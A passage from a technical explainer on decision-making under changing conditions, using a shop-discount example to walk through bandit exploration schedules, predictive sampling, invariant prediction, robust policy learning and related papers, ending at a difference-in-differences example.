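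| Records supplied | Correct predictions | Successful navigation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Same layout, right rule | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Another layout, right rule | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Same layout, wrong rule | 22.0% | 2.4% |

Records from the wrong rule were worse than no records, even though they came from the same layout as the task. With the right rule, records from another layout worked almost as well as records from the same one. A memory system that selected records because their scenes resembled the current one could therefore select records from the wrong rule.

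The researchers chose the records themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a learner would choose the wrong ones. But the right records raised the model's accuracy by 37.3 points and the wrong ones lowered it by only 9.8, so recall would improve its predictions on average if it were right more than about one time in five. The shop needs to be right more often, because the discount gains as much in a week of shortage as it loses in a normal week. It should therefore act on its memory only when a shortage is more likely than not.

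## How should a learner that chooses its own actions check whether a change has ended?

Until now the shop has had fresh measurements each week, because some visitors got the discount and others paid full price. If it stopped offering the discount altogether, it would stop learning what the discount does.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. A learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the result of the one it chose. Its regret is how much less reward it gets than a better-informed learner would, such as one that always knew which action was currently best. To keep regret low, the learner has to mostly use the action that looks best but try the others now and then in case one has improved.

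### An abandoned action

Another shop's discount normally adds 10 sales per 100 visitors, 3 more than it needs to break even. A rival then starts a promotion that the shop does not track, and the effect falls to 4. The discount now loses the equivalent of 3 sales a week, so the shop sensibly drops it. Some weeks later the promotion ends and the discount would be profitable again, but the shop still expects an effect of 4. If full-price sales are the same with or without the promotion, the shop collects no data that could correct this estimate. It misses out on the equivalent of 3 sales a week for as long as it trusts its last measurement.

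If the shop instead believes the effect is 10 when it is really 4, it keeps offering the discount, sees the poor results, and lowers its estimate. A learner that acts on its own forecasts therefore corrects an estimate that is too high as new measurements come in, but may never correct one that is too low.

### How often to try again

To find out whether the promotion has ended, the shop has to offer the discount when it expects to lose money. Suppose offering it to nearly everyone for one week settles the question. This test costs c if the promotion is still running. Once the promotion has ended, the discount is worth g a week.

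If the promotion ends with a hazard of h each week, it lasts 1/h weeks on average. A shop that tests every n weeks therefore runs about 1/(hn) tests too early, and after the promotion ends it waits about n/2 weeks for the next test. Its expected loss is roughly

c/(hn) + gn/2

which is smallest when

n = √(2c/(gh))

Here c and g are both 3. With a hazard of 0.1, the formula gives about four and a half weeks. The table shows the exact expected losses from the last time the shop saw an effect of 4 until it finds out the promotion is over.

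| Weeks between tests | Cost of tests run too early | Profit missed while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0 | 0 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 38.3 | 38.7 |

The interval between tests only needs to be roughly right. Testing twice or half as often as the best schedule adds about 4 to the loss, while never testing adds 3 a week indefinitely. If the shop doesn't know the hazard, it can test often at first and then space the tests out. With the hazard that Laplace's assumption implies, the formula gives an interval of about two weeks at first and about eight weeks once the promotion has lasted 30 weeks.

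The shop could instead keep a tenth of its visitors on the discount all the time. This costs 0.3 a week during the promotion, but the measurements are noisier. With the noise of 6 a week assumed earlier for a small group, a cumulative-sum test takes about six weeks to detect a shift of 6. The total loss is about 19, nearly twice that of a full test every four weeks. A shop with many more visitors would have less noise and might find the permanent test cheaper.

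These figures assume that the discount stays profitable once the promotion is over. Suppose instead that the good spell lasts L weeks on average, counting the week of the test, and that the shop puts the probability that it has begun at p. Running one test is better than never testing if

p · g · L > (1 − p) · c

With L = 10, p only has to be above 1/11, about 9%. The shop can therefore be 90% sure that a test will lose money and still be right to run it. If the good spell lasts only one week, p has to be above 1/2.

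### When the answer soon goes out of date

Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, is a popular way to decide when to explore. At each step the learner draws a plausible value for every action from its current beliefs, then takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore tries each action with the probability that the action is currently best. For the shop, the probability that the promotion has ended is 0.10 one week after an unsuccessful test, 0.19 after two weeks and 0.27 after three, so the shop would offer the discount with those probabilities. On average it would test about every four weeks, which happens to be close to the best schedule.

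But Thompson sampling ignores how long the answer will remain useful. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) defines this "information durability" as how far a reward seen now should change what the learner expects later, and uses a coin game to show how much it can matter.

At each step the learner tosses one of two coins and earns a dollar for heads. It knows that the first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. Between steps there is a 99% chance that someone replaces the second coin with another from the bag, out of the learner's sight.

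The best policy is to toss the first coin every time and earn 99 cents a step. Even if the second coin has just landed heads, the chance of heads on its next toss is only 50.5%, so no result could justify switching to it. With Thompson sampling, the learner draws a value of 1 for the second coin nearly half the time. Since 1 is more than 0.99, it then tosses that coin and earns about 50 cents on average. Overall it earns at most 75 cents a step. The condition for a single test correctly rules out trying the second coin, because success gains one cent for about one step, while failure loses 99 cents.

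Adding more coins makes the problem worse. Suppose there are 500 coins like the second one, and only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads. At almost every step, at least one of the 500 draws is a 1, so the learner tosses a coin that will almost certainly land tails. Liu and colleagues show that with enough coins it earns at most 2 cents a step, when it could earn 99.

The usual corrections for drift don't solve this. Sliding windows, discounting old data and restarting after a detected change all aim to improve the estimate of the current reward. In the two-coin game, the learner's estimate is already as good as possible, since it correctly gives the second coin about an even chance. The learner loses money by paying for information that will be useless by the next step.

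### Imagining the future first

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, predictive sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards instead of a plausible current value. It then works out how much reward to expect from each action now if that sequence were the real future, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

If an action rarely changes, its future rewards are a good guide to its present value. Different imagined futures then lead to very different estimates of that value, and the learner often tries the action. But the second coin's future tosses almost certainly involve other coins. Whatever future the learner imagines, its estimate for the present coin stays between about 0.25 and 0.75, so it never tosses that coin. When nothing changes over time, predictive sampling and Thompson sampling behave identically.

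Between these extremes, the learner explores more when shifts fade more slowly. Suppose shifts in an action's average reward fade as in the earlier model, with a fraction ρ left after each step. The two methods then draw from bell curves with the same centre, but the curve for predictive sampling is narrower. As a share of the variance s² that Thompson sampling uses, its variance is

ρ²s² / (ρ²s² + x)

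where x is the error variance with which all future rewards together would reveal the part of today's value that carries over to the next step. If the noise and the long-run spread of values both have a variance of 1, and the learner has no recent data on the action, the share is 56% for ρ = 0.9 and 0.5% for ρ = 0.1.

To measure regret when the best action keeps changing, Liu and colleagues use an imaginary chooser who knows every future reward but not the current one. For A actions over T steps, they prove that the total regret of predictive sampling is at most

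√(2Aσ²T · (Δ₁ + … + Δ_T))

Here σ limits how widely rewards vary, and Δ_t measures how much information the rewards at step t give about later rewards, beyond what earlier rewards gave. If nothing changes, there is a limited amount to learn, so the sum of the Δ terms levels off and the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If conditions keep changing, there is more to learn at every step, and the bound grows in proportion to T. In some bandit problems no method can avoid such growth.

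If every action changes completely at each step, Δ is zero and so is the bound, because nothing is worth learning. For the two-coin game, the bound is less than a cent a step, while Thompson sampling loses at least 24 cents. The bound is less useful for slower changes. If the first coin lands heads 90% of the time, the chance of replacing the second coin must be above about 0.85 for the bound to prove that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling.

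In simulations with two actions, predictive sampling earned more reward than Thompson sampling at all 15 combinations of fading rates. In another simulation, one action had a higher average reward and changed quickly, while the other had a lower average and changed slowly, so it was sometimes the better choice for a long time. A learner that assumed nothing would change gradually abandoned the slowly changing action. In one run the researchers examined closely, learners that used windows, discounting or restarts made the opposite mistake and tried it often, whether or not it was doing well. Predictive sampling chose it less often overall, but more often when it was doing well.

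Predictive sampling had an advantage in the comparison because it had the true rates of change, while the drift-correcting methods had only summary figures such as the number of changes. The shop would first have to estimate how quickly the effects of its offers change. Predictive sampling also doesn't always adjust its exploration to how long an effect lasts. If an action's reward is free of noise and changes only at fixed intervals, then on most steps the method explores it just as much as Thompson sampling does, however short the intervals are.

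### Experiments that shift their own traffic

A learner's choices can also distort the data it collects. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2023) studies experiments that gradually send more visitors to whichever version looks best and end by selecting one version for everyone.

Suppose a shop compares versions A and B of a page. A earns 4 per visitor on weekdays and 10 at weekends, and B earns 1 less on both. The shop splits 100 weekday visitors equally between them. By chance B looks better at first, so the shop sends it 90 of the 100 weekend visitors.

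| Version | Weekday visitors | Weekend visitors | Simple average | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 5.0 | 7 |
| B | 50 | 90 | 6.9 | 6 |

B has the higher simple average because it had more weekend visitors. An ordinary randomised trial avoids this by fixing each version's share of visitors, but it continues to send visitors to a version that is clearly worse.

Qin and Russo's method, deconfounded Thompson sampling, estimates what each version earns in each recorded context, then averages those estimates over the mix of contexts the chosen version will face after the experiment, as in the last column. For each visitor, the learner draws plausible values for these averages from its beliefs and shows the version with the highest draw. The current day affects how the learner interprets the result but not which version it shows.

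In a simulated week-long experiment with 100 customers a day, ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignored the day, often failed to find a good version. Using the correct analysis for the final choice did not prevent this, because the experiment had not collected the right data.

A method that also adjusted for the day, but always chose the version with the highest optimistic estimate, failed too. In a two-day experiment without noise, one trial shows exactly how the first version does on day one but leaves its performance on day two uncertain. If that uncertainty keeps its optimistic estimate above the other version's, the learner shows it all day and never gets data on how the other version does on day one. Deconfounded Thompson sampling avoids this because it keeps trying any version that still has a reasonable chance of being best. In the simulation, it found a nearly optimal version and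 lost less along the way than a trial that showed the versions equally often.

Qin and Russo state that their model assumes the recorded contexts explain all the outside variation. Suppose a rival's stockout, rather than the weekend, had caused the higher earnings in the second half of the table. The visitor counts and earnings would be the same, but the shop would have no record of the cause and so couldn't adjust for it. It would pick B, and more visitors under the same conditions would make it more confident in that choice.

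Qin and Russo's framework offers a partial remedy by treating the time period itself as a context. Within each half of the experiment, A is ahead of B by 1, whatever caused the rise. This works well when the hidden cause raises both versions equally. If the cause also changes the gap between them, the shop must try both versions often enough in every period to measure that gap, and it still doesn't know what the gap will be next month. Choosing the version with the best average also reflects a belief close to the persistence assumption. Qin and Russo acknowledge that this choice reflects a belief that a version which did best for a couple of weeks will probably continue to do well.

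### Announced and hidden changes

What we can conclude from a test of a learner also depends on how easily the learner can notice a change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) reviews models that adapt without retraining, by reading a record of their earlier actions and rewards. After a change, part of that record is out of date. The survey distinguishes five ways a learner can get evidence of a change, and each has a counterpart in the shop examples.

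| Evidence of the change | Example |
|---|---|
| An explicit announcement | The rival's website says that it has sold out |
| Results that reveal it over time | The discount's measured effect rises over several weeks |
| Results that fit several explanations | A new checkout page appears in the same week as the shortage |
| Delayed results | The shop waits three weeks for returned goods |
| Unreliable signals | A software fault counts some orders twice |

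Run and Ding argue that success with announced changes mostly shows that a model can follow the announcement, and is not evidence that it can detect a hidden change. They recommend at least one test in which old records are harmful and one in which no label identifies the current regime. For a model with a memory, they also want one case where it should discard old records and one where it should bring them back. Otherwise a model could do well by using only recent data if changes never reverse, or by keeping everything if old regimes return.

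### When only a deliberate test can reveal a change

Sometimes a learner gets no evidence until it acts differently. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, consider a robot with a motor that weakens during a task that never uses it. They call such a change dormant. As long as the robot keeps to its task, everything it could observe is as probable with the fault as without it, so no analysis of those observations can reveal the fault. In the formula for detection delay, the information per observation is zero and the delay is infinite. The shop that dropped its discount has the same problem, because even ten more years of full-price sales would provide no evidence about the discount's current effect.

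Nguyen and Huynh's robot therefore makes a limited number of short test movements, each designed to use a particular motor, before it knows what its next task will be. For each test it computes

score = (r · h) / |h|

where r is the difference between the measured movement and the one expected from a healthy robot, and h is the difference that a reference fault would produce. Suppose a joint should turn 10 degrees if its motor is healthy and 6 if the motor has only 35% of its strength. If the joint turns 7 degrees, the result is three quarters of the way to the reference fault. The motor has then lost about three quarters of 65%, or 49%, of its strength, and the robot can roughly double its commands to compensate.

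The robot uses the scores to update the probability that each motor is faulty. It chooses the next test by how much that test should reduce the expected harm to future tasks, relative to the resources it uses. It updates its estimate of a fault's size only when a result is evidence for a fault. After raising an alarm, it can run a few more tests to refine the estimate. It then calculates a cautious minimum for its performance on each possible task, and hands over to a fallback controller if that minimum is too low.

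The table shows how often different ways of choosing tests detected a fault in six simulated robots. The third column gives the best result among the six other methods, apart from random testing, that Nguyen and Huynh adapted for comparison.

| Simulated robot | Random tests | Best other method | Nguyen and Huynh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| Cheetah | 8.5% | 33.5% | 75.0% |
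| Hopper | 88.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Humanoid | 3.5% | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Swimmer | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Two-legged walker | 30.5% | 77.0% | 73.5% |

The choice of test mattered greatly for some robots but hardly for others. Even the best method missed three quarters of the faults in the humanoid. In experiments that limited the number of tests before the next task, Nguyen and Huynh's method detected 20% of faults with two tests and 48% with four, compared with 15% and 37% for the best alternatives.

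The method helped most with severe faults. In two other simulations, a walking robot and a racing car, it did best on later tasks when the faulty part kept 30% of its strength. It was slightly behind the best alternative at 50% and tied with two others at 70%, where the response to a test was hard to distinguish from noise.

In one set of tests with faults of unfamiliar severity, the robot's performance fell below its calculated cautious minimum in 27% of cases, even though it used its fallback 64% of the time. When the robot updated its size estimate after every test, including those that favoured no fault, performance fell below the minimum in 29% of cases and the robot used its fallback 15% of the time.

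Nguyen and Huynh assume that at most one motor changes and that it does not recover. Their method can therefore find a fault that has begun, but it has no schedule for checking whether the fault has gone away. To set one, the robot, like the shop, would need to estimate how likely the fault is to end, how much it would lose by testing, and how much it would gain from using the motor normally again.

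## Which part of a changing relation can be relied on?

The shop can test again to find out whether an effect has changed back, but the tests cost money. It could also look for the invariant component, the part of a relation that has stayed the same in every regime so far, and rely only on that part.

### Predictors that pass in every regime

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this idea to look for causes in data from several regimes, which they call environments. A set of predictors passes their test if a single regression on those predictors fits every regime with the same coefficients and error distribution.

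Suppose the shop wants to predict daily sales from the number of visitors and the number of messages to customer support. Visitors lead to sales, and sales lead to messages. Measured as deviations from their usual levels, in convenient units, they follow

sales = visitors + noise
messages = sales + noise

where each noise term has a variance of 1. The number of visitors has a variance of 1 in ordinary months and 8 during an advertising campaign. With plenty of data, the shop would find the following.

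| Predictors | Coefficients, ordinary months | Coefficients, campaign | Error variance, ordinary months | Error variance, campaign | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 9 | No |
| Messages | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 | No |
| Visitors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Visitors and messages | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Messages alone fail because they are a more reliable sign of extra sales when sales vary more. Two sets of predictors pass, but one includes a predictor that is not a cause. Peters and colleagues therefore keep only the predictors in every passing set, which here leaves visitors.

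This rule limits false discoveries. If the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, that set passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, the overlap of the passing sets can include only true causes.

Direct causes pass the test because sales respond to the number of visitors in the same way, whatever makes that number change. This requires that nothing else about how sales come about has changed and, in the basic version of the method, that no hidden variable affects both visitors and sales. With data from only one regime, even the empty set of predictors passes, so the method identifies no causes. Adding regimes can rule out more sets, which can increase the number of causes it identifies.

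In an example from Peters and colleagues, one gene's activity varied more after researchers knocked out other genes than in undisturbed cells. Once the analysis accounted for a second gene's activity, there was no significant difference, so the second gene passed the test for a stable relation to the first.

This method would fail in week 11 because no set of recorded predictors can pass. The shop would learn that something unrecorded has changed but would get no forecast.

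### Splitting a relation that changes

A relation can change as a whole while part of it stays the same. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, look for that part in a linear model whose coefficients γ can differ at every date:

y_t = x_t · γ_t + noise
γ_t = β + δ_t

The invariant part, β, is the same at all dates, while the residual, δ_t, can change.

Suppose the shop sets one discount for desktop visitors, x₁, and another for phone visitors, x₂, and changes them from day to day. It gets 100 visitors a day on each type of device. The standard discount (x = 1) normally adds 5 sales on desktops and 2 on phones, and a shortage at the rival adds 6 to each.

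| | Normal weeks | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on desktops and phones | 5 and 2 | 11 and 8 |
| Invariant part | 1.5 and −1.5 | 1.5 and −1.5 |
| Residual | 3.5 and 3.5 | 9.5 and 9.5 |

To find this split, the shop first looks for combinations of its inputs that are uncorrelated with each other in every period. If the two discounts vary by the same amount but tend to move together, their sum and their difference have this property. It matters because otherwise a change in one coefficient could distort the estimate of the other. With effects a and b on the two devices, the extra sales are

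(a + b)/2 · (x₁ + x₂) + (a − b)/2 · (x₁ − x₂)

Next, the shop checks which coefficients have stayed constant. The first rises from 3.5 to 9.5 in the shortage, while the second is always 1.5, so the shop can estimate the second from its whole history. It then takes a window of recent days, subtracts the invariant part's contribution to sales, and estimates the first coefficient from what is left. During a shortage this gives 9.5 + 1.5 = 11 for desktops and 9.5 − 1.5 = 8 for phones.

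The persistence assumption still applies to the residual. Lazzaretto and colleagues assume that the coefficients stay roughly constant from the start of the recent window to the date of the forecast. If the rival restocks tomorrow, the 9.5 is wrong. They place no limit on how quickly or irregularly the residual can change before that window.

To use the split, the shop also has to assume that the sum and the difference will stay uncorrelated and that the coefficient on the difference will stay at 1.5. Suppose the next shortage adds 9 sales on desktops and none on phones, so the true effects are 14 and 2. The shop correctly estimates the first coefficient as 8 from the recent window, but it still adds and subtracts 1.5, which gives estimates of 9.5 and 6.5. More data from the new regime won't correct these estimates unless the shop estimates the split again. An ordinary regression on the same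 window would approach 14 and 2 as data accumulated.

In return for this risk, the shop has fewer numbers to estimate from recent data. Let p be the number of coefficients, of which the invariant part accounts for d, and let n and m be the numbers of observations in the history and in the recent window. Leaving out constants, the expected squared errors are, in units of the noise variance, about

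ordinary regression on the window: p/m
invariant part plus residual: d/n + (p − d)/m

With ten coefficients, seven of them invariant, 6,000 past observations and a window of 15, these come to 0.67 for ordinary regression and 0.20 for the split. Ordinary regression would need a window of about 50 to reach 0.20, so the assumption that the coefficients persist would have to hold for more than three times as long.

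### How well the split works

Lazzaretto and colleagues illustrate the method with two coefficients that drift from (3.60, 0.23) to (1.87, 1.23) over 1,000 observations. The invariant part stays at (1, 1.73), while the residual keeps its direction and shrinks in size from 3 to 1. Over the next 350 observations, the residual's signed size ranges from 1 down to about −1.5, where a negative value means its direction has reversed. No value below 1 occurred in the history, but the invariant part is still correct because the coefficients keep moving along the same line.

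Another simulation used ten predictors and a seven-dimensional invariant part. In the history, the changing coefficients ranged from −0.25 to 1, and in the test they were all −1. With enough history, the invariant part alone still explained some of the variation in the outcome, while an ordinary regression on the whole history did worse than always predicting the average. When the learner could also use a recent window, the full method beat ordinary regression with windows of 15 or 20 observations, but the two performed about equally well with windows of 100.

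The real data came from a laboratory light tunnel. A main lamp shines through two polarising filters, and the angle between them determines how much of its light reaches a sensor, while two small LEDs shine on the sensor directly. The researchers hid the angle from the learner, gave it 7,000 readings as history and tested it on the next 1,000, when the angle was much smaller. The table shows the share of variance that each method explained without any recent data. A score of zero means the method did no better than predicting the average.

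| Method | History | New readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Best fit for the worst period in the history | 0.477 | −2.194 |
| Invariant part alone | 0.019 | 0.062 |

Ordinary regression fit the past data best by far, but its error variance on the new readings was nearly 12 times the variance of the readings themselves. Only the invariant part explained any of the variance in the new readings, and it explained just 6%, because most of the light comes from the lamp.

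Based on the physics, both LEDs should belong to the invariant part, but the method found only one invariant direction, which mostly reflected one of the LEDs. The researchers attribute this to a slight chance correlation, about −0.11, between the other LED's brightness and the lamp's. With a window of eight recent readings, the full method did best overall, but only slightly better than ordinary regression on the same eight.

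### A hidden cause that changes the prediction but not the effect

Coefficients can also change when no effect has changed. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose the shop predicts sales from the number of searches on its site, and a hidden level of demand raises both:

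searches = demand + noise
sales = searches + 2 · demand + noise

The noise in searches has a variance of 1. If demand has a variance of v, the best coefficient for predicting sales from searches is

1 + 2v/(v + 1)

This is 2 when v = 1 and 2.6 when v = 4. Searches have become a better sign of high demand, but prompting a visitor to make one more search would still add only 1 sale. A shop that mistook the rise from 2 to 2.6 for a stronger effect of searches would spend too much on encouraging them.

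A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to old cases whose inputs resemble the new ones. It doesn't work here, because the shop's old data reflect the old link between searches and demand, no matter how the shop weights them.

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues instead look for combinations of inputs that the hidden variable does not reach. In their linear model, if those combinations are at right angles to the ones it does reach, the best predictor that uses only the unaffected combinations is the same in both regimes. To find them, the learner minimises

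error on old data + penalty on large coefficients + η · (change in the covariance of the chosen combinations)²

where the last term compares old inputs with new ones. A small η favours accuracy on the old data, and a large η favours stability. The researchers prove that when η is large enough, nearly all the solutions their algorithm could settle on lie close to the unaffected combinations.

Unlike the previous methods, this one needs outcomes from only one regime. For the new regime it needs just the inputs, which often arrive before the outcomes. But the hidden change has to detectably affect those inputs. In week 11 the shop's inputs looked the same as before, so the stability term would be close to zero for every combination, and the method would keep the old forecast.

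### Choosing actions when something is hidden

The same problem arises when a learner uses past records to decide which action suits which person. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Invariant Policy Learning* that invariance matters for such decisions only if some relevant variables are unobserved.

Suppose the discount adds 10 sales per 100 price-sensitive visitors and 1 per 100 others, in every regime. The shop can't see who is price-sensitive, but it can see who came from a price-comparison website. At first 90% of those visitors are price-sensitive, so the discount adds 9.1 sales per 100 among them and is worth offering. Then the website changes its rankings and starts sending mostly loyal customers. Now only 10% are price-sensitive, so the discount adds 1.9 sales per 100 and loses money, even though the shop's past records supported offering it to these visitors.

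If the shop could record price sensitivity, it could pool all its data, because the estimates of 10 and 1 would hold in every regime. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this holds generally when every kind of person can appear in every regime. When something relevant is hidden, they recommend rules that use only signals whose relation to the reward is the same in all regimes. If such signals exist and that relation stays the same, the best of these rules does at least as well in every regime as treating everyone alike.

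Past decisions complicate the search for such signals. Suppose the size of a visitor's basket is a stable signal, but the shop used to offer the discount mainly to visitors from the comparison website. When the website starts sending different people, different people get the discount, so sales change even among visitors with equal baskets, and basket size wrongly fails the test. To correct this, the records can be resampled before the test to look as if the shop had ignored the website when choosing who got the discount.

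In simulations with one stable and one unstable signal, the test usually accepted the stable one. It rejected the unstable one more often as the number of observations rose from 1,000 to 81,000. For the same number of observations, the test was more powerful when they came from more regimes.

The researchers tried the method on records of about 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies from person to person. They sorted 21 research groups into four clusters that roughly matched continents, learned a dosing rule from three clusters and tested it on the fourth. The invariant rules did about as well as rules that ignored the differences between clusters. The researchers see this as stability without a loss of accuracy, but there was no sign of a benefit in these data.

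To create a case where invariance should matter, the researchers removed two genetic factors from the records and added an artificial signal whose relation to those factors differed between clusters. The invariant rules now did better in most of the four test clusters. In one, the method failed to exclude the misleading signal, possibly because the signal's relation to the reward did not differ enough among the three training clusters.

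### Will it hold in the next regime?

All these methods assume that what held in the observed regimes will also hold in the next one. Several statisticians questioned this assumption in comments published in 2016 with the revised version of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen's *Causal Inference by using Invariant Prediction*. Philip Dawid wrote that we have "no warrant to suppose" that invariances found in the observed regimes will persist in an entirely new one.

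His example can be applied to the shop. Advertising brings visitors, and visitors buy things. In every regime so far, both advertising spending and the number of visitors have predicted sales in a stable way. Then a fault on the website turns visitors away. This changes the relation between advertising and sales but leaves the relation between visitors and sales intact. The shop could not have learned from the earlier data which of the two would last. Vanessa Didelez similarly pointed out in the published discussion that the invariance has to cover the future regime as well as the observed ones. This is the identification problem again, since past data alone cannot determine an effect at a future date.

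Knowing how a relation comes about can help. The shop can reasonably expect visitors to remain a better guide than advertising because it knows that advertising works by bringing in visitors. But that knowledge doesn't come from the invariance test.

Having few regimes to compare is a problem even if the future resembles the past. The shop has seen only a normal regime and a shortage, so a coefficient that was the same in both has been checked by just one comparison. Jason Fine and Michael Hudgens add that tests which make fewer assumptions about the errors may have much less power, especially in small samples.

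Peters and colleagues have a good answer to this where the aim is to find causes. When a weak test lets too many sets pass, fewer predictors are common to all of them, so the method returns fewer causes instead of wrong ones. For example, the version that Saengkyongam and colleagues used returned no causes on the warfarin data. Peters and colleagues also prove that even when hidden variables violate their main assumption, any predictor the method returns is at least an indirect cause, provided that independence in the data always reflects the causal structure and not a coincidence.

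The answer does not apply to forecasting or choosing actions, where a weak test lets the learner treat a changing coefficient as fixed or keep a misleading signal, as happened in one of the warfarin clusters. Lazzaretto and colleagues designed their method to keep changing parts out of the invariant part, but they acknowledge that this is hard without a long history. They call estimating the split between the two, which is sensitive to noise, the method's main limitation.

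A test with high power creates the opposite problem. Niels Richard Hansen observed in the same discussion that if invariance fails in one regime, the method can reject every set of predictors, even if some sets are very nearly invariant. He asked for a method that could find approximately invariant models. A forecaster might well prefer a coefficient that has stayed between 1.4 and 1.6 in twenty regimes to no coefficient.

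Even a truly invariant part may predict very little, as in the light tunnel. Lazzaretto and colleagues reply that using the invariant part never does worse than predicting the average, as long as the split holds, and that the learner can add the residual once recent data arrive. For the shop, the invariant part shows that the same discount adds 3 more sales per 100 visitors on desktops than on phones. If the shop can afford to discount for only one group, it should choose desktop visitors, whether or not the rival has restocked. But if it offers everyone the same discount, the invariant parts of 1.5 and −1.5 cancel out, and whether the discount pays depends only on the residual.

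## What protection is there if the assumption is wrong?

The shop can't rule out that the discount's effect will return to normal next week, but it can choose a plan that limits its losses if that happens.

### Planning for the worst effect

Suppose the shop assumes only that the effect in week 12 will be between 4 and 10. The table shows what each plan would earn at those two extremes, compared with the break-even point of 7. Regret is how much less a plan earns than the best plan for the effect that actually occurs.

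| Who gets the discount | Result if the effect is 4 | Result if the effect is 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Half the visitors | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | −3 | 3 | 3 |

If the shop wants the best result in the worst case, it should drop the discount. If it wants to minimize its largest possible regret, a rule called minimax regret, it should offer the discount to half its visitors. In general, when the discount could gain as much as G or lose as much as L, minimax regret means offering it to a share G/(G + L) of visitors.

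The worst-case rule depends only on the lowest possible effect. If the effect could be as high as 30, the shop would still offer the discount to nobody under this rule, but would offer it to 88% of visitors under minimax regret. Minimax regret is also sensitive to the limits, though. With a range from −20 to 10, the shop would offer the discount to only 10% of visitors, even if it thought −20 extremely unlikely, because neither rule uses probabilities. If the hazard is really 0.1, offering everyone the discount earns 2.4 on average in week 12, offering it to half earns 1.2, and dropping it earns nothing.

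Distributionally robust optimisation uses more of the data. It starts from the distribution the learner has observed, considers every distribution within a set distance of it, and picks the action with the highest average reward under the worst of them. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, adapt it to the case where outcomes given the recorded inputs may change but the inputs themselves do not. For a rule that assigns an action to each kind of person x, they maximise

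value = average over x of [lowest mean reward under any Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ δ]

Here P is the observed distribution of rewards for people of kind x, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the formula for detection delay, and δ is the radius. Nobody could check every Q separately, but Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to a search over two numbers. Solving for one of them leaves

lowest mean = max over a > 0 of { −a · ln E[exp(−Y/a)] − aδ }

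If the reward Y is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expression in braces is μ − σ²/(2a) − aδ. It is largest when a = σ/√(2δ), which gives

lowest mean = μ − σ√(2δ)

Suppose the shop's weekly measurements have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6. The lowest mean effect is 8.1 with a radius of 0.05, 7.3 with 0.1, and 6.2 with 0.2. So the shop should offer the discount at the first two radii and drop it at the third. Wang and colleagues used all three radii in their experiments. The shop would need a radius of 0.5 to allow for a full return to 4.

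The average reward will be at least the calculated value as long as the new outcomes stay within the radius. The method also assumes that every action had some chance of being used on every kind of person, and that the records include whatever influenced both the choice of action and the reward.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the radius is a weakness of all such methods, because a small one gives hardly any protection and a large one makes the learner too cautious. The shop also can't reuse a radius from another study, because the radius it needs depends on how noisy its measurements are. If they had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 6, the same return to 4 would require a radius of 4.5. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. On that scale, a drop from 10 to 4 is a distance of 6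 whatever the noise, but the shop still has to decide how large a drop to prepare for.

Critics often say that robust methods are too cautious. Older versions are, partly because they let inputs and outcomes change together. They would protect the shop against a surge in phone visitors even when it can see that its visitors are the same as before. In a simulation with 19,500 records and a radius of 0.1, Wang and colleagues raised the worst-case value from 0.062 to 0.168 by allowing only outcomes to change. The advantage was much smaller when they tested both methods on randomly generated shifts of the same size. The lowest average reward across 100 test sets was 0.217 with their method and 0.202 with the older one.

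Random shifts were therefore much less harmful than the calculated worst case. But this should not reassure the shop much, because the worst case for a normal distribution is a lower mean with the same spread, which is what happens when the rival restocks.

Models can also be trained to minimize their largest regret. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proves that the largest regret of a model trained this way is close to the lowest that any model of its kind could achieve, and that the gap shrinks as data accumulate. This is useful if one model can do well under every distribution considered. No fixed plan does well across the shop's whole range. Even the best one has a regret of 1.5 at both ends, and more data would not reduce it.

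### How large a change would overturn the decision?

The shop can ask how wrong its assumption would have to be to change its decision, as with the breakdown values earlier, instead of fixing a range. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed a way to do this for difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in a group that received a treatment with the change in a group that did not. These studies assume parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment.

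Suppose the shop had introduced its discount for all customers in the north in month 4 and kept full prices in the south, instead of randomising the discount.

| Change in sales per 100 visitors | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | +1 | 0 | +9 |
| South | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
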